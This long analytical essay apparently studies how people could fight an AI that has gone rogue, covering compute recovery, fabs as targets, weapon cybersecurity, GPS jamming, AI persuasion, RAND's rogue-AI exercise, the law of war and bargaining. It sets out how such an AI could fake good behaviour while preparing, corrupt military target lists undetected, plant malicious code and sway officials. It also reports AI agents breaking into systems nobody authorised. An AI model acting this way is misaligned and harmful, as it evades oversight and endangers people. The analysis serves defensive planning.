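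The AI could also do more with the chips it kept, because bombs can't erase methods it has already worked out. If it doubled the efficiency of its software every year, an AI left with a tenth of its chips would be running as many copies as before in a little over three years. That rate is only an illustration, and having fewer chips for experiments would slow the AI's research.

Wear would also reduce the AI's compute, but slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about half of them to faulty chips or chip memory. That is roughly nine such faults a year for every hundred chips. Even if every fault ruined a chip, which is unlikely, half the chips would still be working after seven years. Cooling pumps, power supplies and network equipment also need maintenance, and a few failures in that equipment can shut down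 thousands of working chips. An AI without human workers might therefore have to abandon a building long before the chips in it wore out.

At the protected stage, an AI backed by a government would be much more like the states in the model, because the government could pool the country's chips, repair power lines and conscript workers. But no country makes advanced AI chips entirely on its own. In 2025, the Dutch company ASML was the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines used in the most advanced fabs. Other countries could therefore stop most of the AI's supplies by refusing to sell to its host. Smuggling would be the main way around such an embargo, which would otherwise affect the host roughly as bombing the fabs would affect every country.

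An embargo would not hinder a self-sufficient AI, which could rebuild as fast as its industry could grow. If its power plants, fabs and robots together doubled their output in a fixed time, destroying half of everything would set the AI back by one doubling, destroying 90 percent by 3.3 doublings and destroying 99 percent by 6.6. If a doubling took two years, recovering from a 90 percent loss would take almost seven years. If it took three months, recovery would take ten months, and raids would have to destroy half of the industry every three months just to stop the industry from growing.

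Nobody knows which of these speeds is more realistic. The world's stock of industrial robots took almost seven years to double, but human customers decided how many to buy, and an AI at war would presumably want as many as it could make. A heavily damaged industry is also unlikely to recover evenly. If the AI had ten fabs and lost nine, it could use the last one to make chips for building more fabs. If it had only one and lost it, it would have to rely on its stockpiled chips until it had built another, however many robots it had left.

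### Fabs and robot factories as targets

Fabs are the nearest modern equivalent of Germany's synthetic oil plants because they are enormous, take years to build and cannot be divided among small workshops. The model's author estimates that there are no more than about ten leading fabs and packaging plants, which join finished chips to their memory. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of future AI compute for years.

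But people depend on these fabs too. The companies that run them also make the processors for phones and computers, and many other industries would suffer if the supply stopped. Armies would find it harder to replace their guided weapons and communications equipment. Bombing fabs would also do little at first against an AI that already had plenty of chips.

As long as people control a fab, they can stop its deliveries to the AI without damaging it and resume deliveries after the war. Bombing it would make more sense if the AI or its allies had captured it and nobody could retake it. Even then, people would lose something they needed for their own recovery.

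A fire and an earthquake at a Renesas chip factory in Naka, Japan, show how long less serious damage can last. The fire, in March 2021, burned a small part of the factory. Production restarted after about a month and returned to its previous level after about three. The earthquake, in 2011, shut the site for almost three months, even though as many as 2,500 people a day came to help, many of them from customers and suppliers. A hostile AI could not count on such help. The factory also made older and simpler chips than those in AI data centers, and neither event destroyed it. For a factory flattened by bombs, a better guide is the two years or more that experienced companies need to build a new advanced fab.

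Robot factories would probably be easier to disperse. Ordinary workshops can assemble robots from motors, gears, sensors and electronics made by many suppliers. An AI that expected air raids could spread the work across many sites, as Germany did with ball bearings, though this would slow production. Suppliers of the less common parts might be harder to duplicate, but neither the model nor the history of German industry shows which parts those would be.

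The value of a robot factory as a target depends on how much the AI still relies on people for repairs. While people do most repairs, destroying a factory mainly slows the AI's preparations. Once robots do the repairs, destroying one also leaves fewer robots to restore power plants, data centers and fabs. Attacks on robots and on other industries would then reinforce each other, because each damaged site would wait longer for repair.

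### Times that nobody has measured

Known replacement times for AI hardware vary widely. In 2024, xAI said it had built its first Colossus data center, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and had willing suppliers and plenty of money. In the Gulf, Amazon had not restored its sites after six months. A hostile AI could recover as quickly as xAI built Colossus if it had powerful allies, or it might never recover.

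How long a damaged site stays down depends on the part that takes longest to replace. Even a fab that is running normally needs about three months or more to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. Heavy electrical equipment can take much longer, and in 2025 buyers of large power transformers commonly waited two years or more. A list of spare transformers, generators and cooling equipment would show how many damaged sites people could restart without waiting for a factory. An AI that stole the spares could use them the same way, and they could be worth more to it than a warehouse of chips it had no way to power.

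If Amazon published the share of servers in its damaged buildings that still worked after technicians dried, tested and moved them elsewhere, planners would know whether wrecking a data hall usually destroys the compute inside. The Survey's finding about machine tools suggests it might not. If most servers survived, an attacker would have to stop their owner from removing them, which is hard to do from the air.

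It remains uncertain how much of the rebuilding robots could do. Researchers could test this by damaging a disused data center, sending the people away and letting an AI repair it with the best robots on the market. They would record how long it took to get the servers running again and every job that needed a person. Repeating the trial each year would show how quickly that list was shrinking. A second version could remove the spare parts, so that the robots had to make replacements too. If the robots could repair the building only with parts from human factories, people could still prolong the damage from a strike by withholding those parts.

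## Whether the weapons would work against an enemy inside the networks

Repeated raids did most of the lasting damage at Leuna and in Bahrain, and an air force can repeat a raid only if its weapons keep going where its crews send them. The bombers that attacked Leuna had no software, but a modern missile strike depends on it from finding the target to checking whether the target was destroyed. A hostile AI that was good at hacking might therefore stop a missile without shooting at it.

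### The steps of a strike

Most of the work of a precision strike happens before anyone launches a weapon. Analysts first find the target by comparing satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted messages and older records. They use software to sort this material because there is far too much for people to review. A commander then sends an order to the attacking unit, normally over encrypted radio, a satellite link or a military network.

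The unit plans a route that avoids hills and air defenses. For a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US ships and submarines launch, this takes planning software and a separate control system on board the vessel. In flight, a guided weapon usually works out its position using signals from navigation satellites, such as the American GPS, and inertial sensors that measure its accelerations and turns. After the attack, analysts study new pictures to decide whether to strike again.

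| Step | What interference could cause | Substitutes that need no network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | The site is missing from the list, or a wrong one is on it | Film cameras, paper records, people on the ground |
| Passing the order | The order arrives late, altered or not at all | Couriers, field telephones, printed codes |
| Planning the route | The software fails or sends the weapon the wrong way | Paper charts and a pilot who can use them |
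| Guiding the weapon | The weapon misses | Inertial sensors, laser guidance, unguided bombs and shells |
| Checking the result | A working site looks destroyed, or the reverse | A second aircraft, or a patrol that visits the site |

A strike succeeds only if every step does. If each of the five steps works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the strike succeeds 95 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. If one step works only 10 percent of the time, the strike succeeds at most 10 percent of the time, however reliable the other four are, so an AI could stop most strikes by breaking into the right system.

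The AI would gain most from errors that raise no alarm, such as a target missing from the list or a false picture of a ruined building, because people would go on believing that their campaign was working. An order that never arrives is a much easier failure to fix, because somebody will probably ask where it is and send it again after a few hours' delay.

### What testers have found in the weapons

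The most detailed public evidence on the security of weapons is eight years old. It comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reviewed tests that the military had run on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major weapons under development that went through operational testing had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions. Functions such as targeting a missile and flying an aircraft depend on software, so they might be open to attack.

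The testers mostly used simple tools. A two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A third worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. When one team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack, because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. In another case, the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

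These weapons were still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before troops received them. In one case, though, they had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. Some program officials also dismissed test results as unrealistic, but the tests gave attackers less time than a real enemy could take. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years. A hostile AI that behaved well while it prepared, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would have that much time.

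More encouragingly, one weapon system kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or people with physical access. An AI would need a human helper on the base to attack a system like that, and recruiting one is riskier than hacking.

Later reports show uneven progress. GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more, but that officials had signed some weapon contracts without cybersecurity requirements. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract specifies. GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programs than the year before had completed key cybersecurity assessments in time for the decisions they should inform. Of 19 programs on a faster route for prototypes, four had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them in time. Most programs also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system keeps checking every user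 and device, including those already inside it.

The Air Force, for example, plans to start producing a new radar for the B-52 bomber before running two key cybersecurity tests. Any flaw those tests reveal will be harder to fix, because less time and money will remain before the radar goes into service.

Counts of missed assessments do not show how easily anyone could break into a weapon in service today. The Pentagon's own testers, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), know more but publish little of it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) leaves the cybersecurity results for upgrades to the Tomahawk's planning and control software to a classified document, and the testers had no data yet for two newer versions of the missile. GAO reported in June 2026 that the defense secretary had ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its staff and drop functions that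 the law does not require. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops faster than the office can check them.

### Jamming and accuracy

An enemy can also make a GPS-guided weapon miss without breaking into anything. GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with a stronger signal on the same frequency.

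Russia has jammed GPS signals in Ukraine on a large scale. The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. More than half the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than 10 percent did, according to a confidential Ukrainian evaluation based on direct observation and cited in TURDEF's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*. Ukraine's army then stopped using them, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal. *Jamming JDAM*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes leaked US documents suggesting that jamming has also caused misses by some Joint Direct Attack Munitions (JDAMs), which are ordinary bombs fitted with guidance kits.

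Weapon designers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aimpoint within which half the shots fall. If the misses follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the chance *P* that one shot lands within a distance *R* of the aimpoint is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When *R* equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and *P* is one half, as the definition requires. Because the ratio is squared, accuracy matters a great deal against small targets. The US Air Force has long listed the JDAM's CEP as 5 meters or less with GPS and 30 meters or less without it, as long as the bomb falls for no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft had an accurate fix on its own position at release. The table compares a small target, such as a vehicle, with a building about 100 meters across.

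| CEP | Target of 10 m radius | Target of 50 m radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m (JDAM with GPS) | 94% | almost 100% |
| 30 m (JDAM without GPS) | 7% | 85% |
| 100 m (illustrative unguided shell at long range) | 0.7% | 16% |
| 540 m (American bombing of Germany) | 0.02% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from the Strategic Bombing Survey, which found that about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a CEP of about 540 meters.

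Losing GPS would ruin most attacks on a vehicle but make little difference to attacks on a large data hall or a fab. The AI's most important sites are very big buildings, so they could still be hit. But one bomb hitting a building 100 meters across would not necessarily disable all of it.

By the same formula, if a hit means landing within some fixed distance of the target, Excalibur's hit rate would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent if its CEP grew only about 2.6 times. A moderate loss of accuracy would have been enough to make the shells a waste of money. But the formula assumes that the shots scatter around the target. A false navigation signal or wrong coordinates can send every weapon to the same wrong place, and then firing more of them does not help.

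It is uncertain how well Ukraine's experience applies to other armed forces. According to RUSI, NATO countries have an encrypted GPS signal that resists jamming, though advanced equipment can still jam it. They withhold the signal from Ukraine in case Russia obtains it. The US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on underground nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, and DOT&E found that they "guided accurately to their aimpoints", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. That was a single operation, and nobody has published how much jamming the bombs faced.

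A good test result can also go out of date. In 2014, DOT&E found that the Excalibur 1b shell was as accurate as the Army required, with or without GPS jamming. By 2023, Russian jammers had made Excalibur nearly useless in Ukraine. A clever enemy would keep changing its methods too, so a weapon that passed its tests might work for only the first few weeks of a war.

A hostile AI would still need physical jammers to jam anything. An AI backed by a government could use that government's army, but one hiding on rented servers would have few ways to jam signals. A jammer also reveals its position whenever it transmits.

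### What AI can do to a network in late 2026

Hacking needs no equipment near the target, and AI systems have become much better at it this year. The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Institute staff had reviewed the network's design for security and had not planted any way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts with no human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

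Thesis9 lists three reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first matters less in a war against a hostile AI, which would not have such safeguards. The lack of a security team matters more, since an army at war would be watching its networks closely. But the teams in GAO's 2018 report often went unnoticed by operators who were supposed to be on guard.

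Tests on real products gave more mixed results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the top category, and it did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

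OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model higher. It classifies Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Expert testers saw it get through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two assessments used different targets, so both can be right. If so, the best-protected systems still withstand the model in some cases but not others.

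OpenAI's AI agents have also broken into a system that nobody had asked them to attack, compromising the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test called ExploitGym. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and then built a test that gave models a similar opportunity. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring, but another model could have the same skills and behave worse.

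None of these trials included a missile or a bomber. Weapons often run unusual software, many have no direct connection to the internet, and an AI would have trouble practicing on a system it had never seen. To stop a whole campaign, it would also have to break into weapons made by different companies and, if allies took part, used by several countries. Stuxnet reached an isolated site in Iran, but its makers put a great deal of work into attacking that particular target.

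The AI would have a large advantage in speed. Officials from one weapon program told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months, because a mistake in an aircraft's software can kill the crew. Some weapons could receive new software only when they returned to particular bases. An AI that found a new flaw in an afternoon could use it until the fix was installed. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task AI can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, a pace of improvement that weapon programs have never come close to matching.

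Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute used several of them to search a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real faults they found. OpenAI is giving defenders wider access to Astra's cyber skills than it gives the public. If armed forces used such models to find and fix faults in their weapons before a war, a hostile AI might find far fewer ways in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience now. But searching weapons for flaws this way would be risky if the model used was related to the one the defenders later had to fight.

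### When software picks the targets

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, the first step of a strike. In the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the US military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) puts the first wave at 900 strikes in 12 hours and describes Anthropic's model Claude as part of the military's intelligence software.

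One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Journalists citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said a human makes the final decision and that he does not know what part, if any, Claude played.

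If the press reports are right, an old record was enough to cause the mistake. Nobody has suggested that an enemy tampered with the target list. A precise weapon makes this kind of mistake worse, because a bomb with a CEP of 5 meters will almost certainly hit whatever is at the coordinates.

A hostile AI inside such a system could cause similar mistakes on purpose. It might add schools and hospitals to the target list, which would horrify the public and could end the campaign, or add the data centers of AIs that were helping people. It would do better to leave its own sites off the list, because a strike that never took place wouldn't be investigated the way a wrong strike would. Ordinary errors would also help hide the deliberate ones. Dawn reports that an internal Israeli review found Lavender, a system that picked out people in Gaza as suspected militants, to be right 90 percent of the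 time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it listed were there by mistake, and a few hundred deliberate errors might not have stood out among them.

The AI might not have to break in. If an army's targeting software runs on a company's model and that model turns out to be hostile, the enemy has been inside the network since the software was installed. A copy in a sealed military network could not easily coordinate with copies elsewhere, but it could leave data centers off a list of targets without being instructed to.

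People could catch much of this if they took the time. Dawn, citing The Guardian, reports that Israeli reviewers often spent as little as 20 seconds on a target. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours. Half an hour is long enough to compare an old record with a recent photograph. Spending that long on each target would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift, and the US military has far more analysts than that. Rushing is therefore mostly a choice, though commanders would find it harder to slow down if they thought the AI was copying itself in the meantime.

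People could target the largest sites without the software, because an air force could print a list like Epoch AI's before a war and buildings that size do not move. A corrupted targeting system could do the most harm in the search for smaller sites, since people would have to find those by going through huge numbers of bills, leases and network records.

### Weapons that need no network

Armies fought for centuries without networks, and they could do so again with some of their current equipment. An unguided shell contains nothing to hack. A crew can steer a laser-guided bomb by keeping a laser beam on the target, with no satellite or data link. Inertial sensors receive no signals from outside the weapon, so a jammer cannot affect them. The Tomahawks that the US Navy fired at Iraq in 1991 had no GPS and navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps.

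Each of these has drawbacks. A laser needs reasonably clear air and somebody close enough to see the target. Inertial sensors drift, because every small error in measuring acceleration adds to the error in position. A good set for an aircraft can be off by nearly two kilometers after an hour. Over the minute or so that a bomb falls, the drift is small, as the table's second row shows, but a cruise missile that flew for an hour on inertial sensors alone would have almost no chance of hitting a building. It has to correct its position with maps or pictures, which somebody must first prepare on a computer.

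Unguided weapons are the least accurate option. An air force that bombed as accurately as the Americans did in their raids on Germany would land about one bomb in 170 within 50 meters of the aimpoint. Unguided artillery is more accurate, especially if an observer watches where the shells land and corrects the aim, but an army must first get the guns within range.

Coordination would suffer too. Pilots who cannot receive new orders will attack the target they were given before takeoff, even if it has since changed hands, and air defense crews without a shared picture of the sky may shoot down their own aircraft. Finding targets would also take longer. According to Dawn, a team of human officers might produce 50 targets in a year, while an Israeli AI system called The Gospel produced 100 in less than two weeks. These delays could be fatal against a moving enemy but would matter less against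 buildings, unless the AI used the time to spread.

The supply of simple equipment is also shrinking. GAO's 2018 report found modern weapons more vulnerable than earlier generations, according to Lawfare's *Summary*, but armed forces keep putting new electronics into old machines. The B-52 first flew in 1952, and the Air Force now plans to fit its 76 remaining aircraft with new radar and keep them flying through the 2050s. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that any weapon connected to a network gives an enemy a way to defeat it remotely. It also says the Pentagon would be unlikely to pay for separate digital and analog fleets. It gives the example of an F-35 that crashed in South Carolina in 2023 after one electrical fault disabled its radios, transponder, navigation and helmet display. The crash was a peacetime accident, but it shows how many connected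 systems can fail at once.

Disconnecting a modern weapon from networks would not make it safe if its software was already corrupt. Companies increasingly use AI to write code, and an AI that planned far ahead might hide malicious code in a guidance program years before using it. A missile that nobody has updated since 2015 may be full of flaws, but no AI of 2026 wrote any of its code. Armed forces could deliberately leave some weapons without updates and keep them off networks, but those weapons would then lack improvements that protect them against human enemies, who are much more likely to attack in any given year.

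Exercises could show how much of a modern force would still work without its networks. Air forces already train with GPS jammed, but they publish few results, and losing GPS is much less disruptive than losing every network. A fuller exercise would give an air wing a paper list of practice buildings and two weeks to hit them without satellites, data links or AI. The organizers would record how long each order took to reach a crew, how many sorties the wing flew and how far the bombs landed from their aimpoints. If the wing scored half its usual number of hits, people would still have a serious weapon against large sites. If it scored only a twentieth, they might run out of time or bombs.

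A separate trial could give an AI several months, instead of 41 hours, to attack real weapons on a closed range while their usual crews tried to keep them working. Testers could also plant false entries in a targeting system, and remove a few true ones, without warning the analysts who use it. Varying the time analysts had for each target would show how many targets a day a staff can approve before it starts to miss the errors.

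## Whether people would order the strikes and carry them out

Even a working missile needs somebody to order its launch. A hostile AI could therefore protect a data center without tampering with any weapons, by keeping the people in charge arguing about whether to fire.

Before ordering a strike, a government has to believe that an attack is under way, that an AI rather than a rival state is behind it, that the site matters to the AI, and that destroying it is worth the losses. The AI can often delay a strike by keeping just one of these beliefs in doubt, even if nobody trusts it, because leaders who are unsure about bombing something valuable tend to wait for more evidence.

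### RAND's rehearsal

The Robot Insurgency scenario, one of the *Infinite Potential* exercises mentioned earlier, is the closest thing to a public rehearsal of this decision. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each group had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, in two-hour sessions.

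In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

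The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Vital partner |

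A government can't easily mobilize against China and ask for its help in the same week, so an AI that left misleading traces might gain time and also set its two most powerful opponents against each other. When the players were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive action. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was guilty, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

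Once the players knew the culprit was an AI, all four groups wanted to attack it, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants told RAND that current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response to a rogue AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down machines that private companies own and run. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate.

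RAND built part of this pessimism into the scenario by having the AI spread worldwide before the players knew it existed. The exercise was also meant to find gaps in planning, not to predict what a government would do. But RAND made it too easy in one respect by telling the players after a week that an AI was responsible. In a real government, convincing a skeptical president of that might take months.

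### What AI can talk people into

A hostile AI could add to such doubts by talking to people, and experiments show that current models are good at changing opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

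The average AI shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, though almost 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

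Persuading people also takes much less hardware than running a leading model. A small model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about six points, and by about nine when a larger model picked the best of at least 12 replies. The small model alone would fit on one good gaming graphics card. An AI that had lost nearly all its data centers could still run a great many persuasive chatbots.

A newer series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who competed for cash prizes.

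| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

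When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter little in a crisis that lasted a week. In a longer dispute, the AI would have to keep talking to people to maintain its effect, but hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week.

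Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 14,779 British adults. A conversation with the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If this is also true of other causes, an AI would find it easier to get opponents of a strike to protest against it than to get supporters to do so.

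### From a survey to a cabinet room

These results are far from showing that an AI could win over a minister or a general. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, little depended on their answers, and they heard only one side. A minister deciding whether to bomb a data center would hear from intelligence agencies, military staff and allied governments, and some of them would argue back. An officer who refused an order would risk a court-martial, and a commander could give the order to someone else.

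An AI might not get the chance to talk to people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that passwords and identity checks already restrict access to the places where people talk online, and that these controls will probably tighten as AI becomes more powerful. Commanders who knew they were fighting an AI could also stop taking advice from chatbots.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that no message, however well argued, would make policymakers, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. If people suspected that a message was AI propaganda, it would probably harden their resistance. Weisiger is writing about one country using AI against another, but people would presumably trust an AI even less if it had already killed some of them. In experiments so far, however, telling people that an AI wrote a message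 has not made it less persuasive, though none of those messages came from an enemy in wartime.

However, the AI could argue against a strike without asking leaders to betray their interests. It could tell them that the evidence is thin, that a strike might start a war, and that a rival power would welcome the damage to their economy. Some of this could be true. Karnofsky expects the AI to recruit human allies, who could make the same arguments under their own names, and few people would connect those arguments with the AI.

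An AI that officials already trust could influence them more easily than an unfamiliar one would. An official who has relied on an AI adviser for years may not check everything it says about a crisis, especially when time is short. None of these experiments tested such a relationship, so they may understate what an AI already inside a government could do, even if they overstate what an outside AI could do.

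### Other people's countries

A government convinced it should act still has to consider where the site is. If the site is on an ally's territory, the government needs permission or has to risk the alliance. If it is in a nuclear-armed country that refuses to cooperate, a strike could lead to a much worse war than the one it was meant to prevent.

Data centers make this problem worse because their users can be anywhere. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that armies may rely on servers in neutral countries, and that an enemy who strikes those servers could widen the war. The drone-warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Fortune (2026) that even local wars could become regional or global as armies go after distant data centers. A hostile AI could choose to run in data centers where a strike would risk widening the war.

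Suppose that a strike on a nuclear-armed country carried a 1 percent risk of a war that killed 100 million people. The expected death toll would be a million, before counting anyone in the building. If leaders thought there was a 50 percent chance that the site housed an AI trying to kill a billion people, they could justify the strike even if it lowered that AI's chance of success by only slightly more than 0.2 percentage points. If they put the probability at 1 in 10,000, the strike could not save enough lives to justify the risk, even if it was certain to work. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an AI would put so much effort into seeming harmless. A nuclear-armed host could protect the AI's base only while foreign leaders thought the danger unlikely.

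Harm to civilians would also be an obstacle. Goldstein points out that some data centers may be inside cities, where a large attack could kill many people. At remote sites the harm would mostly be indirect, since the building that runs the AI might also run a bank's systems and hold a hospital's records. The players in RAND's exercise also worried about this, and asked for estimates of how their own emergency measures would affect the economy. People whose jobs or savings depend on the servers would have a reason to oppose a strike even if they had no sympathy for the AI.

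### The law of war

Lawyers could also delay a strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the rules for striking a civilian data center. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. A building becomes one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

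Even if a strike passes this test, the attacker must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and may not go ahead if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A government would have trouble defending the use of a bomb if somebody could safely cut the power or disable the right servers instead.

A data center running a hostile AI's attacks would probably qualify as a military objective, even if the AI used only a small part of it. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, an entire facility can become a target once it contributes to military action. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the other servers in the building as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would. On either view, an attacker has to consider foreseeable deaths elsewhere,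 such as those of patients who lose critical care when a hospital's systems fail, but not mere inconvenience, like being unable to open a banking app.

The rules on lawful targets fit an enemy that stays in one place better than one that can move between buildings in hours. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026) explains that attackers must judge each potential target separately. Proof that the AI was using one data center would not make the next one a target, nor would mere suspicion that the AI might move there. If the AI left a site and was not expected back, the building would become civilian again. Backup copies elsewhere would not in themselves make a strike unlawful, but they would reduce the military advantage of destroying any one site, and so the civilian harm that the attacker could justify.

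It is unclear whether a fight against an AI would legally count as an armed conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* uses a common definition from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which covers fighting between states and prolonged violence involving organized armed groups. An AI without a government behind it is not a state, and lawyers could argue for years about whether many copies of one program are an organized armed group. The law scholar Dustin Lewis writes that current international law essentially presupposes that legal agents are human. Separately, the UN Charter forbids bombing another country without its consent, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval.

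### Why the two sides might not make a deal

Leaders who could order a strike might prefer to negotiate, since most conflicts end without a war. Goldstein analyzes this choice with the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all that remains after the war has destroyed a share *d*. If the AI has a probability *p* of winning, the two sides can expect to get

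AI: *p*(1 − *d*)

People: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The two sides' expected payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the pot that a war would destroy, so peace leaves an extra *d* to share. Suppose the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. Each can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would do better with any deal that gave the AI between 40 and 60 percent.

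The deal falls through if the sides disagree enough about who would win. If the AI and people each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent of the pot from fighting. Together they want 112 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein considers such disagreements especially likely. There has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from, test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and both sides would have reason to bluff. Many people might also refuse to believe that software could negotiate, and assume that they were certain to win.

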